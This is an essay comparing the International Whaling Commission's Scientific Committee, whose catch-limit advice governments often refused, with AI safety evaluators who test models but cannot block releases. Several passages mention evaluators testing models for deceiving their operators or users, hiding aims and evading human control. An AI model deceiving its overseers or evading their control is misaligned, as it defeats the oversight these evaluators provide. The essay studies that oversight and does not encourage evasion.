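# Scientific advice without decision power: the whaling commission's Scientific Committee and AI safety evaluators

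## Who advises and who decides in whaling and in AI testing

The International Whaling Commission, which had 89 member governments in 2026, sets the rules for whaling by vote. Its standing Scientific Committee studies whale populations and advises the governments on what to do, including how many whales of a species their fleets can kill without driving the population down. The scientists have no vote on the rules. For decades the Commission went against their central advice. In the 1950s and 1960s it let Antarctic fleets take more whales than the scientists thought the populations could sustain. From the 1985/86 season it banned all commercial whaling, a moratorium the Committee had not recommended.

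A similar division of labour has developed in artificial intelligence since 2023. Government institutes and independent groups test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping an attacker break into computer networks, and for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who run them. These AI evaluators report their findings, but the companies that train the models, called developers, decide whether to release them.

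The whaling scientists' experience is a useful guide to the evaluators' prospects only to the extent that the two arrangements are alike, which depends largely on their detailed terms.

### The votes and the way out

Fifteen governments negotiated the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) in Washington. Its main text creates the Commission and gives each government one vote. An attached document, the Schedule, contains the working rules on protected species, open seasons, closed waters, minimum sizes and the catch limit, the maximum the fleets may take in a season. The Commission can change the Schedule at its meetings, but changing the main text requires every party to ratify a new protocol.

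Ordinary decisions, including non-binding recommendations, need a simple majority. A change to the Schedule needs three-quarters of the members voting. The fisheries scientist Sidney Holt points out in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere* that if all fifteen original signatories voted, any four of them could block a change. Abstentions do not count as votes. The moratorium passed in 1982 by 25 votes to 7 with five abstentions, or 78 per cent of the votes cast. If the five abstainers had voted against it, the share would have been 68 per cent and the proposal would have failed.

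Winning the vote does not settle the matter, because the Convention also contains an objection procedure, which lets a government free itself from a decision it dislikes. It works like this:

1. The Commission notifies every government of the change, and ninety days begin to run. If nobody objects in that time, the change binds everyone.
2. If any government objects, the change takes effect for no one for another ninety days.
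3. Other governments may now object too. They have until the end of the second ninety days, or until thirty days after the Commission receives the last objection lodged in that period, whichever is later.
4. The change then binds the governments that have not objected. An objector stays free of it until it chooses to withdraw the objection.

The second waiting period has a commercial logic. Suppose the Commission cuts the Antarctic catch and one whaling nation objects. Its fleet can ignore the cut, while its competitors accept a smaller share of the same whales. Those competitors then have a reason to object too, even if they voted for the cut, so a single objection can undo a decision that nearly everyone supported.

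Critics have called the Commission "toothless" for this reason. The International Whaling Commission's *History and Purpose*, an old page from its website, replies that governments would probably never have signed without the procedure, and that an unhappy government could always have left. The second point is plainly right, because under the Convention a government that gives notice by 1 January is out by 30 June. So the Commission, which the scientists advised, could bind only the governments that consented.

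### What the rules had to rest on

Article V of the Convention sets conditions for any change to the Schedule, and two of them can conflict. Changes "shall be based on scientific findings", but they must also take into account the interests of the whaling industry and the people who buy its products.

The two conditions are compatible when whales are plentiful but conflict when a population is falling, because the findings then support a smaller catch while the companies still have ships to pay for. Holt notes that countries which entered Antarctic whaling late, above all the Soviet Union, had invested huge sums in their fleets and so had strong reasons to catch as much as they could. The wording appears to rank the science above the industry's interests, since rules must be "based on" the findings but need only "take into consideration" the interests. But the Convention names nobody to judge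 whether a catch limit rests on the science, and it does not specify how far the limit could depart from the scientists' figure to serve the industry's interests. The governments that voted on the limit also decided whether they had met the conditions.

Another condition in Article V made cuts harder to agree on. The Commission could not limit the number of factory ships (the floating plants that processed the whales) or divide the catch among nations or companies. It could only set a total, and the fleets competed for it until the season closed. Holt considers this one of the most important flaws, because a government voting for a lower total could not know what share its own ships would get.

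The total was set in blue whale units. One unit equalled one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The first Schedule allowed factory-ship fleets 16,000 units a season in Antarctic waters, which could be filled with 16,000 blue whales or, for example, with 10,000 blue and 12,000 fin whales. Whaling companies had devised the unit in the 1930s, when they were restricting production to hold up the price of whale oil, and the ratios roughly reflect how much oil each species gave. The unit was sensible for that purpose, but as a conservation measure it protected no particular species, and a gunner who met one of the last blue whales still had good reason to shoot it.

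The figure of 16,000 also had little evidence behind it. Holt traces it to the senior scientists in the British, Norwegian and American delegations to a 1944 conference. They did not know how many whales there were or whether the numbers were rising or falling, and they assumed that the lull in hunting during the war had allowed some recovery. The Norwegian scientist conceded that if the guess was too high, whaling would "soon be a thing of the past". The governments at the conference thought it more important to agree that there should be a total than to get the total right. The Commission then kept the number until 1953.

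In 1944 the scientists had no estimate of the sustainable yield, the catch that a whale population can replace by its own growth each year. In an unhunted population, births and deaths roughly cancel out, so there is no surplus to take. Hunting thins the population, and the survivors may then eat better, mature earlier and bear more calves. Births then exceed natural deaths, and the difference is the sustainable yield. If hunting goes on too long, so few breeding animals remain that the surplus shrinks again.

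The longer governments put off cutting an unsustainable catch, the deeper the cut needed to stop the decline. Suppose a population of 100,000 whales grows by 4 per cent a year before hunting. Fleets can take 4,000 whales a year without reducing it. If they take 7,000, about 97,000 remain, and at the same growth rate the next year's surplus is only 3,880. Another catch of 7,000 would exceed the surplus by more than before, and the gap would widen every year the catch stayed the same. Yet the Convention did not make sustainable yield the target. Holt records that the Commission formally adopted sustainability as the aim of its catch limits only in 1960, eleven years after its first meeting.

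### The Scientific Committee and its members

Accounts of when the Scientific Committee began differ by a year. *Scientific Committee Handbook* (Donovan and Hammond, about 2010) gives 1950. *Evolution of the IWC Scientific Committee* (Goodman, 2017) gives the same year but cites the handbook, so it adds no independent support. Holt puts the start at the Commission's third meeting, in Cape Town in July 1951, which set up separate scientific and technical committees. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as the start, because the first meeting, in 1949, had already created a joint committee for both subjects. The scientists seem to have done little as a separate group in the early years, since the Commission's list, *IWC Annual Meetings*, shows no meeting place for the Scientific Committee before 1955.

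Each government's commissioner, its representative on the Commission, named the Scientific Committee's members annually, and the Convention left each government to pay its own experts. Holt therefore rejects the common belief that the Commission had created a source of independent scientific advice. The Committee had 11 scientists from seven countries in 1954 and 29 scientists by 1976. In 2004, by Goodman's count, 202 scientists attended, including 41 non-voting scientists whom the Committee had invited for their expertise.

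Governments could still influence the Scientific Committee as it grew. Goodman, a long-standing member of Japan's delegation who writes from a pro-whaling institute in Tokyo, complains that national positions influence the scientists and have polarised their debates. Holt, who campaigned for years against commercial whaling, also describes a committee open to government influence. Their agreement on this point is more believable because the two men would agree on very little about whales.

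Donovan and Hammond report, however, that the Committee avoids settling scientific questions by vote, and that its chair sits with the Commission's head of science, apart from his or her own national delegation, when presenting the results to the Commission.

### The AI evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest of the government evaluators described here. It is a research body inside the government, which gives it £66 million a year. Its more than 100 technical staff test leading models before and after release, including how useful the models are in cyberattacks, how strong their safeguards are, and how well they can evade human control. The institute reports to both policymakers and developers. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in 2025.

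*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, states that the institute "is not a regulator". The institute would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. The department hoped that better tests would lead to better-informed decisions by companies and governments, and that the institute would serve as an early warning system.

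The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. It too began as an AI Safety Institute and took its current name in June 2025. It is federally funded and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, emphasizing threats to national security.

Two private groups do related work. METR, a California nonprofit that relies mainly on donations, measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete without human help. Apollo Research, in London, looks for deception and hidden aims in models, and has tested several for developers before release. It started in 2023 on charitable grants. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) now lists it among the firms that have developed around the British institute.

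None of the four evaluators can stop a release. A developer that reads an alarming report may delay the model, add safeguards, or go ahead. Governments can use the same findings to write laws, and the two state institutes exist partly to inform them. An evaluator that fails to persuade a developer may therefore still influence later legislation. The whaling scientists formally advised only the Commission, although each member could also talk to the government that had sent him.

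### Five powers an adviser may or may not have

Advisers with an advisory-only mandate can study and recommend but cannot bind whoever decides. Their positions can still differ greatly, because binding the decision-maker is only one of at least five powers an adviser might want. The others include choosing what to study, obtaining data, publishing, and receiving a response to their advice.

The Scientific Committee has little control over its own agenda. According to Donovan and Hammond, the Commission sets the broad agenda each year, and the Committee submits its detailed work plan for approval or modification. Goodman cites a 1997 resolution that instructed the Committee not to consider Southern Hemisphere minke whales when applying its formula for safe catches, unless the Commission advised it to. Because a resolution needs only a simple majority, a group of governments too small to change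 a catch limit can prevent the scientists from calculating what that limit might be. The British institute has more control over its agenda, since it adjusts its research within a broad mission.

The Scientific Committee has better access to data than the British institute does. The Convention obliges governments to send in catch statistics and to pass on scientific information as far as practicable, so the Committee is entitled to at least some of the data it needs. For the rest, it depends on agreements with the scientists and organisations that hold the data. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, stress that the British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. It relies on goodwill. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews; access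 returned after 17 days.

Anyone may read the Committee's report once the Commission's plenary session opens. Until then it is confidential, except that members may tell their own commissioners about it. In some years the report and its annexes have run to more than 400 pages. The British institute's founding paper committed it only to sharing results "appropriately" and where it could do so safely. Caution is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model helps to build a weapon is dangerous, but that caution also makes it harder for outsiders to see what the institute found and whether anyone acted on it.

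Neither adviser clearly has the right to a response, let alone the power to have its advice followed. The Commission considers the Committee's report under the relevant agenda items, but no article of the Convention requires it to give the scientists reasons for departing from their advice. The British institute's founding paper likewise gives it no right to a reply from a developer. The Commission or a developer is therefore free to give no specific public response to a reported risk, not even a refusal that the adviser could dispute.

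Neither the Scientific Committee nor an AI safety evaluator can make binding decisions. The Committee makes recommendations, but the Commission votes on what to do, just as the developer decides what to do after an evaluator reports. An adviser that held all four of the other powers would still have only an advisory mandate, but it would be in a much stronger position than one that held none of them.

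### An argument from whaling to AI

One can draw a bleak forecast for AI evaluators from the history of the Scientific Committee. Holt, writing about whales, does not draw it, and neither do Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing about AI. Spelled out, it goes as follows:

1. The Commission repeatedly refused the Scientific Committee's central advice.
2. It refused because the Committee lacked the power to decide.
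3. Refusal eroded the Committee's credibility and influence.
4. AI evaluators stand in the same relation to those who decide about AI models as the Committee did to the Commission.
5. Therefore AI evaluators will be ignored and will lose credibility, unless they gain power over decisions.

The first premise is a historical claim, so it needs cases of refused advice, in which the deciding body considered a specific recommendation and did not adopt it. A general warning that stocks are in trouble is hard to refuse, because a government can agree with it and still leave the catch limit unchanged. The cases also have to show what the scientists formally recommended, which may differ from what they believed.

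The second premise is about what caused the refusals, and the Convention contains several other possible causes. They might have come from the three-quarters rule, the threat of objections, the ban on dividing the catch, or the fact that governments named their own scientists to the committee. Anyone who blames the committee's lack of decision power has to explain how a committee with that power would have fared under a treaty that let any government opt out.

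An adviser can have credibility without influence, or the reverse, though the third premise conflates the two. Credibility is the degree to which people believe the adviser's findings are competent and honest, and influence is the degree to which the advice changes decisions. A minister may believe every figure in a report and still vote to protect jobs in a whaling port. The adviser has then failed to change the vote but kept its credibility, which it may need at the next meeting.

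The fourth premise extends the argument from whaling to AI testing. The comparison holds in one respect, since neither the Scientific Committee nor AI safety evaluators can make binding decisions. But the Commission was a group of governments regulating an industry, whereas an AI developer makes decisions about its own product. The Committee's members also came from the governments that voted, while most evaluators work outside the companies they assess. These differences do not all favour the same side of the argument.

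The conclusion also rests on the assumption, implied by "unless", that power over the decision is the only remedy. But an adviser might instead gain influence through a right to data, a requirement that the developer reply, or a rule that both sides accept before anyone knows the test result.

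## Refused quota advice in the Antarctic, 1954 to 1967

Antarctic whaling is the best test of the claim that the Commission repeatedly refused its scientists' central advice. The Commission voted on a total catch almost every year, the fleets reported how many whales they killed, and from 1963 the scientists had an estimate of how many fin whales the fleets could safely take.

Holt gives the fullest account of the meetings, but he was a party to the dispute, having sat on the special committee whose findings the Commission declined to follow. The limits and catches below therefore come from Norway's official series, the Committee for Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics*, volumes LVI (1965) and LX (1968). Holt's chapter prints a catch of 8,429 units for both 1963/64 and 1964/65, but the official figure for 1964/65 is 6,986. The whaling governments supplied the returns behind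 the series, and some were false, so the real catches were probably higher.

The table covers the main turning points, in blue whale units.

| Season | Scientists' advice | Limit | Catch by factory fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947/48 | None | 16,000 | 16,364 |
| 1955/56 | 14,500, as a first step | 15,000 | 14,874 |
| 1958/59 | A cut, no figure | 15,000, after objections to 14,500 | 15,301 |
| 1960/61 | A cut, no figure | None | 16,434 |
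| 1963/64 | Under 2,500 for fin whales alone | 10,000 | 8,429 |
| 1964/65 | A drastic cut | None; 8,000 by voluntary agreement | 6,986 |
| 1965/66 | 2,500 at most | 4,500 | 4,091 |
| 1966/67 | Well under 3,000 | 3,500 | 3,512 |

### Small cuts and a wave of objections

In 1953 the Commission lowered its inherited limit of 16,000 units for the first time, to 15,500. The next year a scientific sub-committee reported that Antarctic fin whales, like blue whales, were declining. Its members could now tell a whale's age from ridges on its baleen (the plates that filter its food) and, in females, from marks left on the ovaries by past pregnancies. They thought the fleets might safely take 11,000 to 12,000 units a year, but they expected the governments to reject such a cut, so they recommended only a first step, to 14,500 units in 1955/56. The Commission did not adopt this recommendation, but recorded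 an opinion that tighter restrictions might soon be necessary. A year later it set limits of 15,000 units for 1955/56 and 14,500 from then on.

The Netherlands, whose scientists disputed the decline, objected to the limit of 14,500. Seven other governments then objected too, including the United States and Canada, which had no Antarctic factory ships. In 1956 the Commission again voted for 14,500, this time for one season, and set a standing maximum of 15,000 for any season. If a later limit failed, 15,000 would apply instead.

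By 1958, most of the scientists had warned for two years that the catch was too high, but they had not recommended a specific limit. The Commission voted that year to keep the limit at 14,500 blue whale units. The Netherlands, which wanted 16,000, opposed the motion, while the other four governments with Antarctic fleets (Britain, Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union) let it pass. After the meeting all five objected to the decision, and the limit for 1958/59 went back up to 15,000.

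The extra 500 units, or 1,000 fin whales, were a small addition to a catch of that size. By then the five governments were quarrelling mainly about their shares of the catch. Since the Convention did not allow the Commission to divide it, Britain had suggested at the 1958 meeting that the five do so by a separate agreement. In London that November they provisionally gave the Soviet Union 20 per cent, but the other four could not agree how to split the rest. Norway announced on 29 December that it would leave the Convention unless they reached a settlement, and the Netherlands gave notice two days later. Both left in mid-1959, so the Commission lost authority over two of the five fleets.

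### The promise of 1960

In 1960 Britain tried to bring the two governments back by proposing to suspend the Antarctic limit for at least two seasons, so that the five could settle their shares before anyone set the total. The Commission agreed. Several governments announced voluntary limits for their own fleets, but the combined total was high. The 1960/61 catch of 16,434 units was the largest in the official series, which starts in 1947/48. The fleets took another 15,253 the next season.

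Britain also proposed that three specialists in population dynamics, the mathematical study of how animal numbers change, should estimate the sustainable yield of the Antarctic whale populations. The specialists would come from countries without Antarctic fleets. Under the proposal, the Commission would bring the catch limit into line with the scientific findings by 31 July 1964. The resolution passed without dissent, though Japan supported it only in principle. It later became clear that Japan's delegates did not want to promise to follow the advice before it was written.

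American diplomats worked hard privately for the plan. The United States had promoted similar commissions for other fisheries around the world and feared that the collapse of this one would weaken the rest.

The Committee of Three consisted of Douglas Chapman from the United States, Radway Allen from New Zealand, and Holt. John Gulland, of the fisheries laboratory at Lowestoft in England, joined later, making it the Committee of Four. They worked with the Commission's scientists, but the resolution deliberately did not require their report to go through the Scientific Committee, whose members the governments had named. On paper they were not fully independent, since Holt was British and Britain kept an Antarctic fleet until 1963. The governments accepted him because he worked for the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the United Nations agency responsible for fisheries.

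Nobody could count the whales in an ocean that size, so the scientists had to infer their numbers from the whaling records. In the simplest case, if fleets kill 10,000 whales and a boat then needs a tenth more searching time to find the next one, the fleets have probably removed about a tenth of an original population of around 100,000. A real estimate also has to allow for births, natural deaths and better boats. The ages of the whales in the catch help scientists estimate births and deaths, because a heavily hunted population contains few old animals.

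The scientists and their assistants put more than a million data points onto punch cards for a computer, which was still a novelty in this field. Some trends were clear without a computer. According to the Committee for Whaling Statistics, the average catcher boat killed 1.92 whales a day in 1955/56, excluding sperm whales. By 1963/64 it killed 1.10, even though its engine was about 50% more powerful. The fleets were killing around a third of the whales present at the start of each season, according to Gulland's *The Plight of the Whales*, and whales breed far too slowly to replace that many.

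The work finished at least a year late because the whaling countries did not authorise the £8,000 for a joint meeting of the scientists in time. The Commission therefore had no findings to discuss in 1962. The limit for 1962/63 went back to 15,000 units, but the fleets could find only 11,306.

### What the Commission did with the findings in 1963

The Committee of Three gave its final report to the Commission in 1963. It concluded that blue and humpback whales were in danger of extinction and needed complete protection for many years. Fin whales could sustain a catch of about 5,000 a year, or 2,500 units, but the population would grow only if the fleets took substantially fewer. Continued catches above 5,000 would reduce the population to near extinction in 10 to 20 years. If the fleets stopped catching fin whales after the coming season, the population would recover in about 11 years to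 a level that could supply 20,000 whales a year.

Delegates proposed limits of 4,000, 10,000 and 12,000 units. The Commission chose 10,000, the figure that Japan and the Soviet Union had put forward.

The Commission refused the scientists' advice on fin whales, though by a smaller margin than the raw totals suggest. Its catch limit was four times their estimate of the sustainable catch, but that estimate, 2,500 units, was for fin whales alone. The limit also covered sei whales and any blue whales that the fleets could still legally take. The scientists had no estimate for sei whales, a smaller species that the fleets were hunting more and more. In 1963/64 the fleets killed 13,870 fin whales, nearly three times the estimated yield for that species.

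The Commission accepted much of the advice on humpback and blue whales. It banned humpback catching throughout the southern hemisphere and closed most Antarctic waters to blue whaling, but left open an area north of 55° south where Japan wanted to keep hunting a smaller type of blue whale. These concessions gave up relatively little, because few whales of either species were left to catch. In 1962/63 the two species together had made up about 9 per cent of the catch in units, and fin whales more than 80 per cent.

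Holt reports that many of the commissioners who voted for 10,000 preferred 4,000. They expected at least three of the whaling governments to object to the lower limit, and Holt thinks they were almost certainly right. The limit would then have gone back to 15,000, so they settled for one that the whaling governments would accept. Holt is the only source here for these motives, but the treaty text reprinted by the US Marine Mammal Commission supports his account of the risk. The old limit applied in 1962/63 "or in any subsequent season", so it would have stayed in force after a successful objection.

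The lower limit of 10,000 units seems to have saved some whales, even though the fleets took only 8,429. By 1963 the five governments had at last agreed on shares, so each national fleet had its own quota. Japan's share was 46 per cent, or 4,600 units, and its fleets took 4,600.1. The Soviet fleets took 2,001 units against a quota of 2,000. The shortfall came from the Norwegians, who found barely half of their 2,800 units, and from the Dutch. A limit of 15,000 would have entitled Japan to 6,900 units. Its fleets might not have found that many, but they could have kept hunting after reaching 4,600.

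Several governments doubted that more research was worthwhile, and some felt strongly that the Commission should not pay for it if it did not use the results. Others recalled the promise of 1960, which the members then reaffirmed on a show of hands. About £3,000 was at stake in the motion to continue the research for another year, which passed by 6 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions.

### The deadlock of 1964

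The Commission met at Sandefjord, Norway, in June 1964, five weeks before its deadline for acting on the scientific advice. Gulland reports that the scientists' forecast of the 1963/64 fin whale catch was within 150 whales of the result, and that there was "little or no argument" with their findings at the meeting. Japanese scientists estimated a higher fin whale yield, but even their estimate was below the limit then in force.

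The United States and Australia proposed 4,000 units for the coming season, 3,000 for the next and 2,000 for the one after. The four governments that still had Antarctic fleets voted against the proposal, which denied it a three-quarters majority. The Commission also rejected a proposal from Norway and Iceland for 6,000 units, one from Japan and the Soviet Union for 8,500, and finally one from the Netherlands and Norway for a ceiling of 8,000. Opponents of the deepest cuts cited the clause in Article V about the interests of the whaling industry and said their companies could not survive such restrictions.

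This time a failed vote would leave no limit at all, because in 1963 the Commission had replaced the open-ended limit of 15,000 units with one of 10,000 for 1963/64 only. By the previous year's reasoning, this should have made the governments without fleets even readier to compromise. They refused, and the Commission explained in its annual report that they were "unable to vote for any limit substantially higher than warranted by this evidence". They may have lost little by refusing, since later in the meeting the whaling governments announced a voluntary limit of 8,000 units, the same as the last proposal the meeting had rejected.

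The fleets took 6,986 units in 1964/65, a total they reached only by catching more sei whales. The fin whale catch fell by almost half, to 7,308, while the sei whale catch more than doubled, to 19,874. That was about a third of all the sei whales in the Antarctic, according to *The New Whaling Agreements* (1965), a note in the conservation journal *Oryx*. The scientists still had no firm advice on sei whales.

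### Two protests

The whaling commission had asked the FAO to take over the assessment of whale populations. Near the end of the Sandefjord meeting, the FAO's observer delivered a warning from the head of his organisation that the commission could not expect such help if it used the results "merely for the organization of the more efficient destruction of the resource". (Holt's chapter dates the meeting to 1963 in this passage but calls it the sixteenth, which closed on 26 June 1964 according to the Marine Mammal Commission.)

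The worry was that a good estimate of how many whales remained, and where, could help not only a conservation body but also companies deciding how many ships to send out for one more season. The FAO did not carry out its threat at that stage. It formed a working group that reported on the populations in 1965, and it continued to supply assessments until it withdrew in 1969.

The second protest came from the Scientific Committee's chairman, the Norwegian whale biologist Johan Ruud. He resigned in 1965, saying that he would not preside over a committee whose advice the Commission continually ignored. No other member would take the chair. When the Committee met in June, Chapman agreed to serve as its rapporteur, reporting its conclusions to the Commission without formally leading it. That month, the American Society of Mammalogists (1965) passed a resolution deploring the Commission's failure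 to heed sound advice, especially that of the Committee of Four.

It is hard to credit either the FAO or Ruud with the Commission's 1965 cut, because the governments had other reasons to act. Norway's fleets had just caught only 57 per cent of their share of the voluntary limit. The Dutch had sold their one factory ship to Japan in October 1964, leaving three governments with Antarctic fleets, down from five. Still, the FAO had something the Commission wanted, and it kept working with the Commission after the cut. Its warning may have helped, but the surviving account does not show whether it did.

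### The cuts of 1965 to 1967

The Commission held a special meeting in London in May 1965. According to *The New Whaling Agreements*, the Commission's scientific advisers wanted a limit of no more than 2,500 units for the coming season, this time for all species together. The United States proposed 3,000, the Soviet Union 4,000 and Japan 4,500. The members agreed unanimously on 4,500 and promised further cuts. A British minister told Parliament that by 1967/68 the limit would be low enough for the whale populations to begin recovering (Hansard, 1965).

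The Scientific Committee was unhappy with the figure but recognised it as the first major cut. In June 1965 it asked the Commission to turn the promise into a binding rule, and said that otherwise the limit should be about 2,500. The Commission agreed to the rule, though it refused the scientists' number for the next season. The new wording in the Schedule, as the Marine Mammal Commission reprints it, required the total catch in 1967/68 to be "less than the combined sustainable yields" of fin and sei whales. No government objected.

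By June 1966 the scientists had estimated that the fleets could sustainably take 4,500 fin whales and between 4,500 and 7,500 sei whales a year, or 3,000 to 3,500 units in total. They urged the Commission to set the quota far enough below 3,000 units for fin whales to begin recovering, and asked it to consider a complete ban on killing them. The Commission set the quota at 3,500, the top of the estimated range. In 1967 the estimate was 3,100 to 3,600 units, and the Commission chose 3,200, with only Japan and the Soviet Union opposed. That was below most of the range, so the Commission could reasonably say it had kept its 1960 promise, three years late.

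The scientists had repeatedly asked for a separate limit for each species. Without such limits, the fleets in the 1966/67 season killed 2,893 fin whales, well below the estimated yield of 4,500, but 12,368 sei whales, when even the most optimistic estimate of the yield was 7,500. Six sei whales counted as one unit, so the fleets could greatly overhunt them while the total in units stayed fairly modest. In the three seasons from 1964/65 the factory fleets killed nearly 50,000 sei whales. Shore stations in the southern hemisphere, which the limit did not cover, killed additional sei whales. Early in 1966 scientists estimated that the stations' catch was about 30 per cent of the combined sustainable yield of blue, fin and sei whales.

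Sanada, who was not part of the dispute, reaches a similar judgement in *British whaling policy in the 1970s*. He writes that the special meeting "paid heed" to the independent scientists and partly corrected the earlier failure. He thinks the later rules still fell short because of the continued use of the blue whale unit, gaps in the science, false catch reports, and the fleets' move to the North Pacific, where the Commission did not yet limit catches.

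### Whether decision power would have helped

The second premise of the bleak argument is that the Commission refused the advice because its scientists lacked the power to decide. But even if the Convention had let the Committee of Three set the limit for 1963/64, and the committee had chosen 2,500 units, any government could still have objected and let its fleets ignore the limit.

The whaling governments would very probably have objected to a limit that cut their whole catch by more than two-thirds, since they had refused to give up even a few blue whales. At Sandefjord in 1964 the Commission followed the scientists' advice and voted to close the last Antarctic waters still open to blue whaling. Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Britain and the Soviet Union all objected, so the area stayed open to them. Blue whales were by then so rare that the fleets found only 20 in the following season.

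Dorsey (2014), in *Science Whaling and International Conservation*, says that the Commission's structure "effectively required unanimity". The formal requirement was only a three-quarters majority, but he is right in practice about any rule that mattered to the whaling countries. Gulland puts more weight on the three-quarters rule, which decided the vote in 1964. Under a simple majority, however, the American and Australian proposal would have passed and the same four governments could have objected to it.

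Under a treaty without an objection procedure, governments could not have opted out of a catch limit, but they could still have left the treaty, as Norway and the Netherlands did in 1959. To make their advice binding, the scientists would have needed authority over governments that could not easily opt out or leave. That is a much larger power than a vote on the catch limit, and the Commission lacked it too.

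Much of the trouble before 1962 came from the fight over national shares, which made every whaling government wary of a lower total catch limit. The Netherlands was in the hardest position. Norway had several factory ships and could keep one at home when the limit fell, but the Dutch had only one, and it had to catch enough to cover its costs. The Dutch therefore wanted a guaranteed quota before they would discuss a total. This helps to explain why the Commission suspended the limit in 1960, when most of its scientists wanted a cut.

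Disagreement over national shares was probably not the main obstacle to accepting the advice. The five governments signed their agreement on shares in June 1962 and had all ratified it by April 1963, but the Commission still refused the advice on fin whales in 1963 and again in 1964. The agreement probably did make later cuts easier, because a company could now sell its ship with the quota attached, and Japan bought several. The number of factory ships fell from 21 in 1961/62 to 9 in 1966/67.

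Holt offers a more troubling explanation, drawn from the mathematician Colin Clark. By 1975 Clark had shown that companies hunting a slow-breeding animal may not want to conserve it, even if they can trust their rivals to do so. Most people in the 1960s had assumed that such trust would be enough to make whaling companies want to conserve whales.

In the earlier example, a population of 100,000 whales grows by 4 per cent a year. If each whale brings a profit of £1,000, a company that kills only the yearly growth takes 4,000 whales and earns £4 million a year indefinitely. If it kills all 100,000, it earns £100 million once, which it can invest at, say, 8 per cent to earn £8 million a year indefinitely without sending out another ship. The whales are in effect an investment that pays 4 per cent, and the company can do better elsewhere. If other investments paid only 3 per cent, the company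 would earn more by keeping the whales.

The example leaves out the cost of whaling. The last whales are expensive to find, so a company might stop before it had killed them all. Killing the whales quickly would also take many ships, which last twenty years or more and would soon be idle. Clark found that the most profitable course was to reduce the population steadily, more slowly than the fleets could have. Holt thinks the negotiations over limits and quotas achieved this, whatever the delegates believed they were doing.

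Gulland was more hopeful in 1965. He pointed out that nobody owned a whale until it was killed, so no company's accounts showed a loss when the population shrank. He proposed giving the whales to a United Nations agency, which would pay the whalers to stop, let the populations recover, and then earn a surplus of about £20 million a year. Clark's argument implies that ownership alone would not have been enough, because a private owner who could earn a higher return elsewhere would still have killed most of the whales. An agency might have spared them, but only if it accepted a lower return or valued whales for some other reason.

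The events of 1963 and 1964 fit Clark's account somewhat better. By then each government had a fixed share, so its fleets no longer lost whales to a rival by waiting, at least within a season. The whaling governments still resisted deep cuts. This is weak evidence, because the agreement covered only a few seasons and ships from other countries could still have entered the hunt. Clark's argument also describes what a company would do if it cared only about profit, and does not prove what anyone intended. Delegates said that their companies were too poor to survive a cut, and companies with ships to pay off might well have said so without any plan to abandon whaling. The Soviet fleet belonged to a state, which did not need to earn what a private investor would.

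Even so, the whaling governments had strong reasons to resist and a legal way to escape, whether or not the scientists had a vote. The second premise therefore does not explain the Antarctic refusals. At most, giving a scientific body the power to set limits would have forced the governments to object openly each time, which they had shown in 1958 and 1964 that they were willing to do.

### Late adoption as influence

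The cuts of 1965 to 1967 might have come without the scientists' advice, since the whales were running out and the catch would have fallen anyway. Holt quotes the whaling historians Tønnessen and Johnsen, who observed that the Commission lowered the limit only once the fleets could no longer fill it. That is broadly true of the overall limit up to 1965, though the Japanese and Soviet fleets were still filling their own quotas.

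The scientists do seem to have affected the later decisions. Setting a limit tied to the sustainable yield requires an estimate of that yield, and in 1966 and 1967 the Commission chose figures within the scientists' range. The limit also reduced the catch. In 1966/67 all three countries stopped when they reached their quotas, after an average of 97 days in a 117-day season. Had they continued at the same rate, they would have taken roughly 700 more units, equal to more than 4,000 sei whales. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) names better scientific advice as one important reason for the Commission's gradual turn towards conservation.

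The scientists had influence, but it came after most of the damage. In 1954 they thought the fleets could take 11,000 to 12,000 units a year without reducing the populations, but by 1966 they had lowered their estimate to 3,000 to 3,500. Both figures were rough, and Holt now considers the advice of the period far too optimistic, because the fleets had reduced the blue, fin and sei whales much further than anyone realised. He doubts that anyone can know whether following the advice promptly would have saved the whales or the industry.

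## What developers do with AI evaluators' findings

The Commission's 1963 refusal is easy to document because the scientists had given it a number. AI evaluators seldom give a developer anything it could refuse as clearly. They usually report only what a model did in a test, such as deceiving its user or helping with a cyberattack.

A complaint that developers ignore evaluators can mean several things. A company might release a model that the evaluator advised it to hold back. It might give no specific public response to a reported risk. Or it might fix the problem without saying so, or announce the fix without mentioning who found the flaw. To an outsider, a company that did nothing looks the same as one that made a fix quietly, although the evaluator may have changed the product in the second case and had no influence in the first.

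### Why evaluators seldom recommend anything

Evaluators and developers mostly describe the evaluator's job in ways that leave little room for recommendations. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's mission as equipping governments with "an empirical understanding" of how safe the most advanced systems are. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's critical abilities and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers themselves evaluate whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and that outside assessors "complement and support" that work.

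Evaluators also have a good reason not to call a model safe or unsafe overall. A team that has tested a model for hacking skills knows little about whether it would help someone make a poison. The British institute says its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety".

The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* quotes that admission to criticize the whole arrangement. It objects that developers may carry on until an outsider shows that a particular system is dangerous, and argues that the company should have to show that the system is safe. The whaling scientists faced much the same burden of proof in the 1950s, when the fleets kept hunting while the Netherlands disputed the decline of the fin whale.

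### A count of public responses

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examines how often AI companies act on what outsiders find. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler collected reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations and sorted the findings in stages.

| What the researchers counted | Number |
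|---|---|
| Evaluation reports published from March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with no specific and proportionate public response | 154 (86% of 179) |
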